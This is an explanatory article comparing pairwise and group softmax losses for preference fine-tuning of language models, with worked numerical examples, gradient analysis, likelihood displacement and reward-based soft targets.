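# Softmax losses over groups of responses versus pairwise comparisons in preference fine-tuning

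## What is the difference between comparing two responses and comparing a group?

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training in which developers adjust the model toward the answers that people like. They give the model a prompt, draw several complete outputs, called *responses*, and collect judgments about which are better. A loss function then turns the judgments into changes in the model's weights. Most methods compare two responses at a time. Others compare a *group* of K responses to the same prompt in a single training example. These methods often use a softmax, which turns K numbers into K probabilities that sum to one.

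### One prompt, four responses

The prompt "What is 17 × 24? Show your working" might receive four responses. Response A splits 24 into 20 and 4, adds 340 and 68, and gets 408. Response B gives 408 with no working. Response C follows the same steps as A but makes an addition error and gets 398. Response D adds 17 and 24 and answers 41. The four responses form six pairs, and a human or model judge could choose the better response in just one pair, in all six, or in any number in between.

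| What the judge reports | In this example | Pairs it settles, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison | A is better than C | 1 |
| Only the winner | A is the best of the four | 3 |
| A full ranking | A, then B, then C, then D | 6 |
| A score for each response | 9, 6, 4 and 1 | 6, plus the size of each gap |
| Right or wrong | A and B right, C and D wrong | 4 |

The last row depends on how many of the four responses happen to be right. If only A had been right, the marks would identify the better response in three pairs, and if all four had been right, in none. Such a *silent group* is a problem for GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each response against the average of its group.

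*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) places the first three rows in one family, borrowed from the study of consumer choice, in which a person looks at a set of items and reports the top few in order. Reporting one item gives the winner, reporting all of them gives a full ranking, and a set of two gives the ordinary pairwise comparison. Scores and right-or-wrong marks differ because a judge can give them to one response without looking at the others.

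### From a score difference to a loss

To train on comparisons, developers need a number for each response and a rule that links the numbers to the judge's choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\sigma(r_A-r_B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two responses, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each response a 50 percent chance of being preferred. If one response scores 1 point higher, its chance is about 73 percent, and if it scores 3 points higher, about 95 percent. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change them.

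In the older approach, the scores come from a *reward model*, a separate network trained to predict how much people would prefer each response. Reinforcement learning then pushes the *policy*, the model being trained, toward responses with high scores. A penalty keeps the policy close to the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data.

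Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. They began with the same goal as the reinforcement-learning stage: as much reward as possible, minus a constant $\beta$ times a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model. Mathematicians already knew the form of the best policy for that goal. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ the reference model's probability, multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and divided by a normaliser $Z(x)$ that makes all the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

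$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy's probability and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model's. The first term is the *implicit score*. It is cheap to compute, since one only has to run both models over the response and compare the probabilities they assign. The second term is hopeless in practice, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. But $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. Two responses to one prompt share it, and it drops out when one subtracts one reward from the other. Putting what remains into the Bradley-Terry model gives the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) for one comparison:

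$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The response $y_w$ is the chosen one (w for winner) and $y_l$ is the rejected one (l for loser). Training minimises the average of this loss over all comparisons in the dataset. When the policy and reference model are identical at the start, both implicit scores are zero, the predicted chance that the chosen response wins is one half, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the policy raises the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and pairs whose implicit scores are in the wrong order get the most weight in the update.

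Beta sets how far the policy must move from the reference to produce a given score. With beta at 0.1, a lead of 1 means that the ratio of policy to reference probability is about 22,000 times larger for the chosen response than for the rejected one. A small change per token (the word fragments that a model writes one by one) is enough to produce this difference, because the probability of a response is a product over all its tokens. For a chosen response of 200 tokens, it takes about 5 percent more probability per token, even if the rejected response's probability stays the same.

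The same derivation works for more than two responses, because a constant that all K responses share cancels in a softmax just as it does in a difference. Rafailov and colleagues note that their method also works with the Plackett-Luce model, which generates a ranking by drawing the best item from a softmax, removing it from the set, and repeating the draw on the rest. Tang and Feng therefore treat DPO as the two-response case of a larger family that includes the softmax losses.

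### How pairs come out of groups

The theory allows groups, and developers often have them, but most reduce the groups to pairs before training. This procedure goes back at least to OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. In earlier work on summaries, researchers had trained the reward model on comparisons of two outputs. To gather comparisons faster, OpenAI showed its labelers four to nine responses at once and asked them to rank them. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each task yielded 6 to 36 comparisons.

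At first the researchers shuffled all these pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfit in a single pass, learning the quirks of the training pairs and doing worse on new ones. Pairs from one ranking are highly correlated, and each response could appear in as many as K−1 separate updates. The researchers then kept all the pairs from one prompt together in a single training example and averaged the pairwise loss over them, which is the *all-pairs loss*. Accuracy on held-out comparisons improved greatly. The change also saved computation, because with nine responses the reward model scores each response once and reuses the nine scores for all 36 differences.

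The full ranking can be rebuilt from the 36 pairs in the InstructGPT procedure, but the loss treats them as separate comparisons even though they came from one act of judgment. If a labeler mistakenly ranks the worst of nine responses first, that one mistake produces eight wrong pairs. OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, so such mistakes could be common. Because pairs from one ranking are not independent, the six pairs from a full ranking in the table above are also worth less than six independent opinions.

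Later pipelines discard far more. A common source of training pairs is *UltraFeedback* (2023), a public dataset of about 64,000 prompts with four responses each. GPT-4 rated every response on criteria such as honesty and helpfulness and wrote a critique of it. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, used the dataset to train a chat model with DPO. For each prompt, they kept the response with the highest mean rating as the chosen one and picked one of the other three at random as the rejected one. They picked at random, rather than taking the lowest-rated response, to make the pairs more varied and the task harder. DPO therefore used only half of the roughly 256,000 responses. The pairs also left out the ratings on separate criteria, the critiques and the size of the gap in mean rating, so DPO treated a 9 against an 8 the same way as a 9 against a 2.

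*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, takes the opposite view of the rejected response. Updating the UltraFeedback recipe with a stronger judge and stronger models to write the responses had brought no improvement, with an average of 55.4 over nine benchmarks against 55.5 for the previous dataset. The suspected cause was that the responses had all become too good, which left little contrast within a pair. Making sure that every group included responses from weaker models raised the average to 56.3. Changing only the choice of rejected response, to the lowest-scored one, then raised it to 57.4. That last gain of 1.1 points is modest, but it shows that the result of pairwise training depends on how the pair is chosen, so a comparison with a group loss depends on it too. The lowest-scored response is not always the best one to reject, however, since *Finding the Sweet Spot*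 (2025) favours one about two standard deviations below the group's mean reward.

This practice is still in use. For *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a reasoning model for Cantonese, the developers sampled four responses to each prompt and had Gemini 3.5 Flash judge them. They combined its ratings with measures of language and length into a composite score. The chosen response was the highest-scoring one that met certain other conditions, such as having a longer final answer than the rejected response. The rejected response was the lowest-scoring of the other three. They kept the pair only if the two scores differed by at least 1.0. This method discards at least two of the four responses to every prompt, and it discards the whole prompt if the pair's scores are too close.

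Keeping only the top and bottom of a group loses information in a subtler way. In the multiplication example, knowing that A is best and D is worst settles five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of B and C unknown. A DPO example built from A and D contains just one of those five. Tang and Feng argue that such reductions can distort the judge's preferences as well as waste them. How much a model would have learned from B and C is harder to say, and depends partly on whether the judge can tell them apart.

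### Two effects and three budgets

To test a group loss, one could train one model with DPO on a single pair per prompt and another with a softmax on all K responses. If the second model performs better, the improvement could come from the different loss, the additional responses, or both.

A third run, using the all-pairs loss on exactly the same responses as the softmax loss, helps separate the effect of the loss from the effect of using more responses. It needs groups of at least three responses (K ≥ 3), because for two responses the softmax equals the sigmoid of their score difference, which makes the softmax and pairwise losses identical. Comparing the softmax loss with the all-pairs loss isolates the effect of the loss, and comparing the all-pairs loss with DPO on a single pair roughly isolates the effect of using more responses.

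In *GroupDPO*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) compared training on a single random pair, on all pairs, and with the softmax loss in one set-up. For each prompt, they collected responses from several models, scored them with a reward model, and formed a group of 16 from the eight highest and eight lowest. They then discarded the scores, which left eight good responses and eight bad ones in no particular order. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model scored 25.2 with a single random pair, 32.1 with all pairs and 31.9 with the softmax. On this one test, the gain came with the extra responses, and the choice between the two group losses made no visible difference. The test is small, and the example is here only to show that adding responses can matter when the choice of group loss does not.

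Even with this design, the group runs used more computation per prompt than the single-pair run, because they processed 16 responses instead of two. Whether that is fair depends on which resource one holds fixed.

Suppose a developer can collect 1,200 responses. With two per prompt, they cover 600 prompts and give 600 comparisons. With eight per prompt, they cover only 150 prompts, but fully ranking each group gives 28 pairs per prompt, or 4,200 in total. The second dataset has seven times as many pairs but a quarter as many prompts, and the pairs within each group are correlated, which was a problem for InstructGPT. If judges name only the winner of each group, the second dataset gives 1,050 pairs.

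The limiting resource may be labels, responses or training computation. When people judge the responses, ranking eight takes longer than comparing two, but probably not 28 times as long, even though the ranking yields 28 pairs. The InstructGPT team used rankings for that reason. In reinforcement learning with long answers, generating the responses takes the most computing power. *Olmo 3* reports using about 5 times as much computing power to generate responses as to train on them for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and about 14 times as much for the 7-billion-parameter one.

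A dataset like UltraFeedback already includes four responses and four sets of ratings per prompt, so using all four requires extra resources only for training. Much of that extra requirement is memory. Leng and colleagues explain that a straightforward implementation must hold the intermediate results for every response in the group until it has computed the joint loss, so memory use grows with K. Their own method first computes how strongly each response should affect the update to the model's weights, then processes the responses separately, which requires one extra pass through the model.

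## How do the pairwise and softmax losses work?

All the losses in this section start from the same K numbers, the implicit scores $s_1,\dots,s_K$ of the responses in a group. They differ in how they combine these scores with the judge's labels. Most of them use the softmax over the group:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_j}}$$

These softmax probabilities compare the K responses only with one another. Response $i$ can have a softmax probability of 0.455 even if the model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of generating it, because the model could generate countless responses outside the group.

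### Five losses in one notation

Suppose the judge has ranked the whole group, and number the responses from best to worst. The all-pairs loss applies the DPO loss to each pair and takes the mean:

$$L_{\text{pairs}}=-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\log\sigma(s_i-s_j)$$

The loss also works with less complete labels. If the judge only sorted the responses into a good set $P$ and a bad set $N$, the mean runs over pairs with one response from each set. If the judge only picked a winner, the mean runs over the K−1 pairs that include the winner. *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024) uses this second version as one of its baselines.

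The winner softmax needs only the best response. It is the loss that trains ordinary image classifiers, with K responses in place of K classes:

$$L_{\text{win}}=-\log p_1=-s_1+\log\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_j}$$

The Plackett-Luce loss uses the full ranking and adds up one winner softmax for each draw:

$$L_{\text{PL}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{s_j}}$$

Chen, Tan and colleagues, in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, developed a loss called S-DPO for language models that recommend films, books or music. The prompt lists what a user has chosen before, the preferred response is the title of the next item the user picked, and the rejected responses are other titles drawn at random. With $w$ for the preferred response and $N$ for the rejected ones, the loss is

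$$L_{\text{S-DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(s_w-\log\sum_{j\in N}e^{s_j}\Big)$$

This loss is the winner softmax in another form, because $\sigma(a-\log b)=e^a/(e^a+b)$. It also resembles a DPO comparison between the preferred response and its strongest rival, since the log of a sum of exponentials acts as a soft maximum. Chen and colleagues derive it from the Plackett-Luce model by summing the probabilities of all rankings that begin with the preferred item. The probabilities of the possible orders of the remaining items sum to one, so only the probability of drawing the preferred item first is left.

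When a group has several good responses, Leng and colleagues average a separate S-DPO loss for each one. Each loss compares one good response with only the bad responses, so the good responses don't compete with one another.

Multi-Preference Optimization (MPO), which Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, propose, treats the good responses as a single block. Its loss is based on the chance that one draw from the softmax lands anywhere in the good set:

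$$L_{\text{MPO}}=-\log\frac{\sum_{i\in P}e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\in P\cup N}e^{s_j}}$$

All five losses reduce to DPO when K = 2. The all-pairs loss has a single term, and in the other four the fraction inside the logarithm becomes $e^{s_w}/(e^{s_w}+e^{s_l})$, which equals $\sigma(s_w-s_l)$.

### The gradient of the winner softmax

To see what a loss teaches, one can ask how a training step changes each score. The winner softmax has two parts. The term $-s_1$ has derivative −1 for the winner and 0 for every other response. The derivative of $\log\sum_j e^{s_j}$ with respect to $s_i$ is $e^{s_i}$ divided by the sum, which is $p_i$. Together they give

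$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{win}}}{\partial s_1}=p_1-1,\qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{win}}}{\partial s_i}=p_i\quad\text{for } i>1$$

Training moves against the derivative, so it pushes the winner up by one minus its softmax probability and each other response down by its own softmax probability. The downward pushes add up to the upward push.

The scores depend on the model's weights through the log probabilities. If $g_i$ is the gradient of $\log\pi(y_i\mid x)$ with respect to the weights, the training step moves the weights in the direction

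$$\beta\Big(g_1-\sum_{j=1}^{K}p_j\,g_j\Big)$$

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so all scores are zero and every $p_j$ is 1/K. The update direction is then the winner's gradient minus the mean gradient of the group. With four responses, the winner's gradient has a weight of 3/4 and each of the others has a weight of −1/4.

The best-against-each pairwise loss starts in the same direction as the softmax. It weighs all K−1 pairs equally at first, so its step is proportional to the winner's gradient minus the mean gradient of the other responses. The softmax includes the winner in the mean, which only multiplies the result by 1−1/K. So for winner-only feedback, any difference between the softmax and the set of pairs arises later in training, once the scores have spread out.

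### Four responses under three losses

Suppose the judge ranks the four answers to 17 × 24 in the order A (correct, with working), B (correct, without working), C (an addition error) and D (the wrong operation), and that partway through training their implicit scores are 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The exponentials of these scores are about 2.72, 1.65, 1 and 0.61, and their sum is about 5.97. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives softmax probabilities of 0.455, 0.276, 0.167 and 0.102.

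The winner softmax loss is −log 0.455, or about 0.79. For the Plackett-Luce loss, A wins the first draw with probability 0.455, B wins the second against C and D with probability 0.506, and C beats D with probability 0.622. The product is 0.143, so the loss is 1.94. Of the six pairs, three have a score difference of 0.5 and a DPO loss of 0.474 each, two have a difference of 1 and a loss of 0.313 each, and one has a difference of 1.5 and a loss of 0.201. The mean DPO loss is 0.375.

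These totals are on different scales. With all scores at zero, the winner softmax starts at log 4 (1.39), the Plackett-Luce loss at log 24 (3.18), since there are 24 possible rankings, and the mean all-pairs loss at log 2 (0.69). How each loss distributes its push is more informative:

| Response | Softmax probability | Push, winner softmax | Push, Plackett-Luce | Push, mean all-pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
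| A (score 1) | 0.455 | +0.545 | +0.545 | +0.138 |
| B (score 0.5) | 0.276 | −0.276 | +0.218 | +0.045 |
| C (score 0) | 0.167 | −0.167 | −0.097 | −0.045 |
| D (score −0.5) | 0.102 | −0.102 | −0.665 | −0.138 |

The losses differ most on B, which is a correct answer. The winner softmax gives B about half of the total downward push because the label only shows that B lost to A. The two losses that use the full ranking raise B because it beats C and D.

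D gets 19 percent of the downward push from the winner softmax, 76 percent from the all-pairs loss and 87 percent from the Plackett-Luce loss. The Plackett-Luce figure is high because D loses all three draws, and the last, against C alone, is close. C loses two draws but wins the third, so its downward and upward pushes mostly cancel.

The numbers in the all-pairs column are smaller because they are divided by six. A constant factor like this has little effect with common optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient, but it matters when developers add another term to the loss, because it changes the balance between the two terms.

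If the judge had marked A and B as right and C and D as wrong, without ranking them further, all the set-based losses would raise both good responses but divide the upward push differently. The all-pairs loss over the four good-bad pairs gives 59 percent of the push to B, the lower-scoring good response, and the averaged softmax of Leng and colleagues gives it 57 percent. MPO gives B only 38 percent, because its loss depends on the good set's total, and a response that already has a larger share of that total gets a proportionally larger push. A single good response with a very high score is enough to bring the MPO loss near zero, however low the other good responses score.

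### Which rejected responses get the most push?

The winner softmax pushes each rejected response down in proportion to $e^{s_i}$. A rejected response whose score is 1 higher than another's gets 2.7 times the push, and one whose score is 3 higher gets 20 times.

Pairwise losses also push harder on high-scoring rejected responses, but the weight of a pair, $\sigma(s_l-s_w)$, can't exceed 1. This limit matters when the policy has the order wrong. Suppose the winner has a score of 0 and three rejected responses have scores of 3, 2 and 1. The pair weights are 0.95, 0.88 and 0.73, so the best-against-each loss divides its downward push almost evenly, at 37, 34 and 29 percent. The winner softmax divides it into 67, 24 and 9 percent. When the winner is far ahead, the two losses nearly agree, because $\sigma(-d)$ is close to $e^{-d}$ for a large lead $d$. The softmax therefore concentrates more than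 the pairwise loss on the highest-scoring rejected response mainly in groups that the policy still gets wrong.

Chen and colleagues see this as the main advantage of S-DPO. They say the loss focuses on "hard negatives", the rejected items that the model is most likely to recommend by mistake. But the implicit score measures how much the policy has raised a response's probability relative to the reference model, not how likely the response is. Every score is zero at the start of training, so the loss gives the same weight to a rejected response the model often writes as to one it almost never writes. Chen and colleagues note that the implicit score matches the model's absolute preference when the reference model rates all responses about equally. That may be true for film titles when the model knows little about the user's taste, but it is unlikely for long answers from a chat model.

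A higher beta concentrates the downward push on the highest-scoring losing responses and makes the push fade sooner. With beta at 0.1, the four scores in the example mean that the log probabilities of the responses have moved by +10, +5, 0 and −5 from the reference model. Under the winner softmax, B, C and D then take 51, 31 and 19 percent of the downward push. If the same policy had a beta of 0.01, the scores would be 0.1, 0.05, 0 and −0.05, and the split would be nearly even, at 35, 33 and 32 percent. With a beta of 1, the scores would be 10, 5, 0 and −5, and B would take over 99 percent of the push, but the total push would be small because A would already have a softmax probability of 0.993.

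Values of beta from different papers are not directly comparable. Chen and colleagues settle on 1, for responses that are only as long as a title. Leng and colleagues try values from 2 to 15, but they divide each log ratio by the number of tokens in the response, so for a 200-token answer their beta of 5 works like an ordinary beta of 0.025.

### Weighting pairs by rank

A ranking loss doesn't have to treat all pairs alike. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, point out that the all-pairs and Plackett-Luce losses, like DPO on a single pair, ignore how much better one response is than another. Their alternative, LiPO-lambda, comes from research on search engines. It is an all-pairs loss with a weight on each pair:

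$$L_{\lambda}=-\sum_{i<j}\Delta_{ij}\log\sigma(s_i-s_j),\qquad \Delta_{ij}=|G_i-G_j|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{D(\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{D(\tau_j)}\right|$$

The gain $G_i=2^{\psi_i}-1$ depends on the quality label $\psi_i$, a number between 0 and 1. The discount $D(\tau_i)=\log(1+\tau_i)$ depends on $\tau_i$, the response's current rank in the group by the policy's implicit scores. Search engineers grade a page of results by dividing each result's gain by its discount and adding up the quotients, so a good result counts for more near the top. The weight $\Delta_{ij}$ is how much the group's grade would change if responses $i$ and $j$ swapped places.

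For a group with a human ranking, Liu and colleagues label each response with the number of responses it beats, divided by K. In the example, the labels are 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The policy already orders the responses correctly, so their ranks are 1 to 4. With logarithms to base 2, the pair A and D has a weight of 0.388 and the pair C and D has a weight of 0.013, about 30 times less. All the upward push goes to A. D gets 56 percent of the downward push and C gets 42 percent, while B barely moves. LiPO-lambda thus concentrates on the top response, much as the winner softmax does, but without pushing the runner-up down much.

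The ranks come from the policy, so the weights change during training. If the policy had placed A third and D fourth, the weight of that pair would be 0.047, an eighth of its earlier value, because swapping responses near the bottom of the list barely changes the grade. Most of the correction would then come from the pairs between A and the two responses wrongly placed above it. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research on search ranking in which weights based on the model's current order worked better than weights based on the labels' fixed order.

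With K = 2 there is one pair, and its weight depends only on the two labels, so LiPO-lambda is DPO with more weight on pairs with a larger quality gap.

### When good responses lose probability

All the losses above depend only on differences between scores, so subtracting 3 from every score in the example would leave each loss unchanged. With beta at 0.1, the subtraction would make all four responses about ten trillion times less likely. The lost probability would have to go to responses outside the group, which the judge has not evaluated.

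Large shifts of this kind happen in practice. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained a small model, Pythia-410M, with DPO on a public set of human preferences. The log probability of the chosen responses fell by 11.90 and that of the rejected ones by 26.35. The margin between them grew by 14.45, which lowers the loss, even though the chosen responses became more than 100,000 times less likely. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that chosen and rejected responses also both lose probability on held-out test data, so the fall is unlikely to be a quirk of the training examples.

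In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement*. They consider it benign if the probability moves to responses as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. They produced both in a very simple setting, with one prompt and single-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and much of it went to versions of "Yes". In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate dropped from 74.4 percent to 33.4 percent.

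A short calculation shows how this can happen. Let $g_+$ and $g_-$ be the gradients of the log probabilities of the chosen and rejected response. A DPO step moves the weights along $g_+-g_-$. For a small step, the two quantities of interest change in proportion to

$$\text{margin: }\ \|g_+-g_-\|^2\qquad\qquad \text{chosen log probability: }\ \|g_+\|^2-g_+\cdot g_-$$

The margin can't shrink, because a square is never negative. But the chosen response loses probability whenever the overlap $g_+\cdot g_-$ is larger than $\|g_+\|^2$, because pushing the rejected response down then lowers the chosen one by more than the $g_+$ term raises it. If $g_+$ is (1, 0) and $g_-$ is (2, 1), for example, the chosen log probability changes by −1 and the rejected one by −3, so the margin grows by 2.

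The overlap tends to be large when the two responses are similar. Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score of the same form, using the network's internal vectors for the two responses instead of the gradients. They find that this score identifies the training pairs that cause the most displacement. Their analysis also explains the odd result with "No" and "Never". The model's vectors for the two tokens share a large component that roughly corresponds to their negative meaning. Subtracting one vector from the other removes most of that component, and the remainder can point toward an unrelated or even opposite token.

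Other explanations cover part of the problem. *MaPPO* (2025) describes one for chosen responses that are typical of the reference model, such as those it has already trained on. The log ratio of policy to reference can't be positive when averaged over the reference model's own samples, so a typical response can only lose probability. But Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models that had not first been trained on the chosen responses.

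*The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) attributes the fall to a different imbalance. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the derivative of the loss with respect to that probability grows without limit, while the derivative for the chosen response vanishes. This argument is incomplete because training changes the model's weights, not the probabilities. A tiny probability responds very little to a change in the weights, which cancels the effect of the large derivative. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the two log probabilities are equal in size and opposite in sign, so the imbalance must come from the gradients $g_+$ and $g_-$.

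When training lowers a token's probability, the model's own softmax over possible next tokens determines where much of that probability goes. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, a training step that pushes the last one down raises the raw scores of the other three in proportion to their probabilities, so the top token's score rises most. After the softmax converts the scores back to probabilities, the top token's probability has risen and the other three have fallen. Researchers call this the squeezing effect. Where the chosen and rejected responses share the same text up to some position, the upward push on the chosen token counteracts the effect at that position. After the responses diverge, nothing counteracts it at the rejected response's positions. The effect can also spread to other text because the model uses the same weights throughout. In the experiment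 by Mouiche and Bahi, the model's single most likely output gained 5.85 log units while unrelated responses lost 27.55.

A group loss replaces the gradient of a single rejected response with a weighted average of several. With one preferred and three rejected responses, each rejected response contributes a third of that average at the start of training, so a near-duplicate of the preferred response does less damage than it would as the only rejected response. This may be why Chen and colleagues saw the implicit scores of preferred items rise more steadily under S-DPO than under DPO, although their rejected titles were random and probably unlike the preferred one. The average can still overlap too much with the preferred response's gradient, especially when all K responses come from one model and share most of their wording.

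Gupta and colleagues show that the MPO loss converges only as the probabilities of the bad responses approach zero. The same is true of DPO, whose gradient shrinks as the margin grows but doesn't reach zero at any finite margin.

### Adding a likelihood term

A common remedy is to add the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning, the negative log-likelihood, on the good responses:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L-\alpha\log\pi(y_+\mid x)$$

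The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the new term. With this term, lowering all the scores by the same amount raises the loss instead of leaving it unchanged, because the good response becomes less likely and the term grows.

The earlier calculation shows how much the term has to do. Let $c=\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ be the strength of the DPO push at margin $m=s_+-s_-$. After a small step, the chosen log probability now changes in proportion to

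$$(c+\alpha)\,\|g_+\|^2-c\;g_+\cdot g_-$$

In the example with gradients (1, 0) and (2, 1), the chosen response gains probability when $\alpha$ is larger than $c$. Since $c$ shrinks as the margin grows and $\alpha$ doesn't, the likelihood term gets relatively stronger over training. For any fixed overlap, it eventually becomes strong enough to raise the chosen response's probability.

The same property is also a drawback. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) warns that a fixed $\alpha$ comes to dominate the update and raises the risk of overfitting to the chosen responses. In the length-normalised version that Leng and colleagues use, $\alpha$ is 1 and beta is often 5. At the start, when the margin is zero, the preference part pushes the chosen response up 2.5 times as hard as the likelihood part. Once the margin passes about 1.4, the likelihood part pushes harder, and training increasingly resembles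 imitation of the chosen responses. Leng and colleagues still consider the likelihood part essential for group losses, because several of their runs without it improved at first and then collapsed.

With a group, developers also have to decide which responses count as good. In the multiplication example, the winner softmax pushes B down harder than either wrong answer, and a likelihood term on A alone does not directly counteract this. Leng and colleagues apply the term to every response in the good set, which would include B if each response were labeled either right or wrong.

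Another remedy, used by Mouiche and Bahi, is to reduce the push on a rejected response once its average token probability is low. On the same small model, the log-probability of the chosen responses then rose by about 1.2 instead of falling by 11.9, and the margin grew by about 8.5 instead of 14.45. Razin and colleagues change the data, removing the pairs whose responses are most similar by their score. In their refusal experiment, this preserved refusals better than adding a likelihood term did.

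## What changes when every response has a score?

The labels in the previous section put responses in order or sort them into good and bad. Scores also give the size of the gap between responses. If a judge scores the four answers to 17 × 24 as 9, 6, 4 and 1, then A beats B by 3 points and B beats C by only 2. Neither the winner softmax nor the Plackett-Luce loss can use that difference. To use it, developers need a rule that turns scores into the probabilities a policy should assign to the responses, and the objective behind DPO already contains one.

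### The best policy for a given reward

Written out in full, the objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)-\tau\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The first sum is the policy's average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the policy equals the reference model and positive otherwise. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much the average reward must increase to offset a given amount of drift from the reference model. The derivation of DPO used $\beta$ for this constant, but we use $\tau$ here because the two will differ.

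The best policy follows in two steps. Since $r=\tau\log e^{r/\tau}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\tau\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Dividing it by its own sum over all possible responses, $Z(x)$, gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{Z(x)},\qquad J(\pi)=\tau\log Z(x)-\tau\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

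The term with $Z$ doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the policy equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. With a temperature of 2, if one response scores 4 points more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by $e^2$, about 7.4.

As in the derivation of DPO, the obstacle is $Z$, which sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the responses of 200 tokens alone contribute $10^{1000}$ terms.

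### From every response to K of them

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, avoid the sum by means of a guessing game. Someone draws one response from $\pi^*$ and K−1 from the reference model, shuffles them, and asks which is the odd one out. If it is response $i$, the probability of the whole draw is

$$\pi^*(y_i)\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j)=\frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{Z}\prod_{j=1}^{K}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j)$$

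The product on the right includes all K responses, so it is the same for every $i$, and so is $Z$. Both cancel when one divides by the total over the K possibilities. What remains is the *reward-softmax target*:

$$q_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

Now play the game with the current policy in place of $\pi^*$. The same steps give a softmax over $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is the softmax of implicit scores from the previous section with beta at 1. Training makes the second answer match the first, through the cross-entropy

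$$L=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}q_i\log p_i,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i}=p_i-q_i$$

The winner softmax has the same derivative with $q=1$ for the winner and 0 for everyone else. The scores change only the target, and the temperature decides by how much:

| Response | Judge's score | Target, τ = 5 | Target, τ = 2 | Target, τ = 0.5 | Winner label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.472 | 0.756 | 0.997 | 1 |
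| B | 6 | 0.259 | 0.169 | 0.002 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 0.174 | 0.062 | 0.000 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0.095 | 0.014 | 0.000 | 0 |

At the start of training every $p_i$ is 0.25, so a temperature of 5 pushes the correct but terse answer B slightly upward, while a temperature of 2 pushes it downward. As the temperature approaches zero, the target becomes the winner label, and for K = 2 the loss becomes DPO. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, similarly describe DPO's label as a target that puts all its weight on one of two responses and cannot represent near-ties.

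A soft target also lets the gradient reach zero at finite scores, which never happens in DPO. It reaches zero when $s_i=r_i/\tau+C$ for every response, where $C$ is any constant shared across the group.

Temperature ($\tau$) and beta ($\beta$) need separate symbols because both affect where training stops. The implicit score is $\beta$ times the log ratio, so the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/(\beta\tau)}$, and the penalty on drift is $\beta\tau$. When $\beta$ is small, even a target that only mildly favors high-scoring responses can change the policy a lot.

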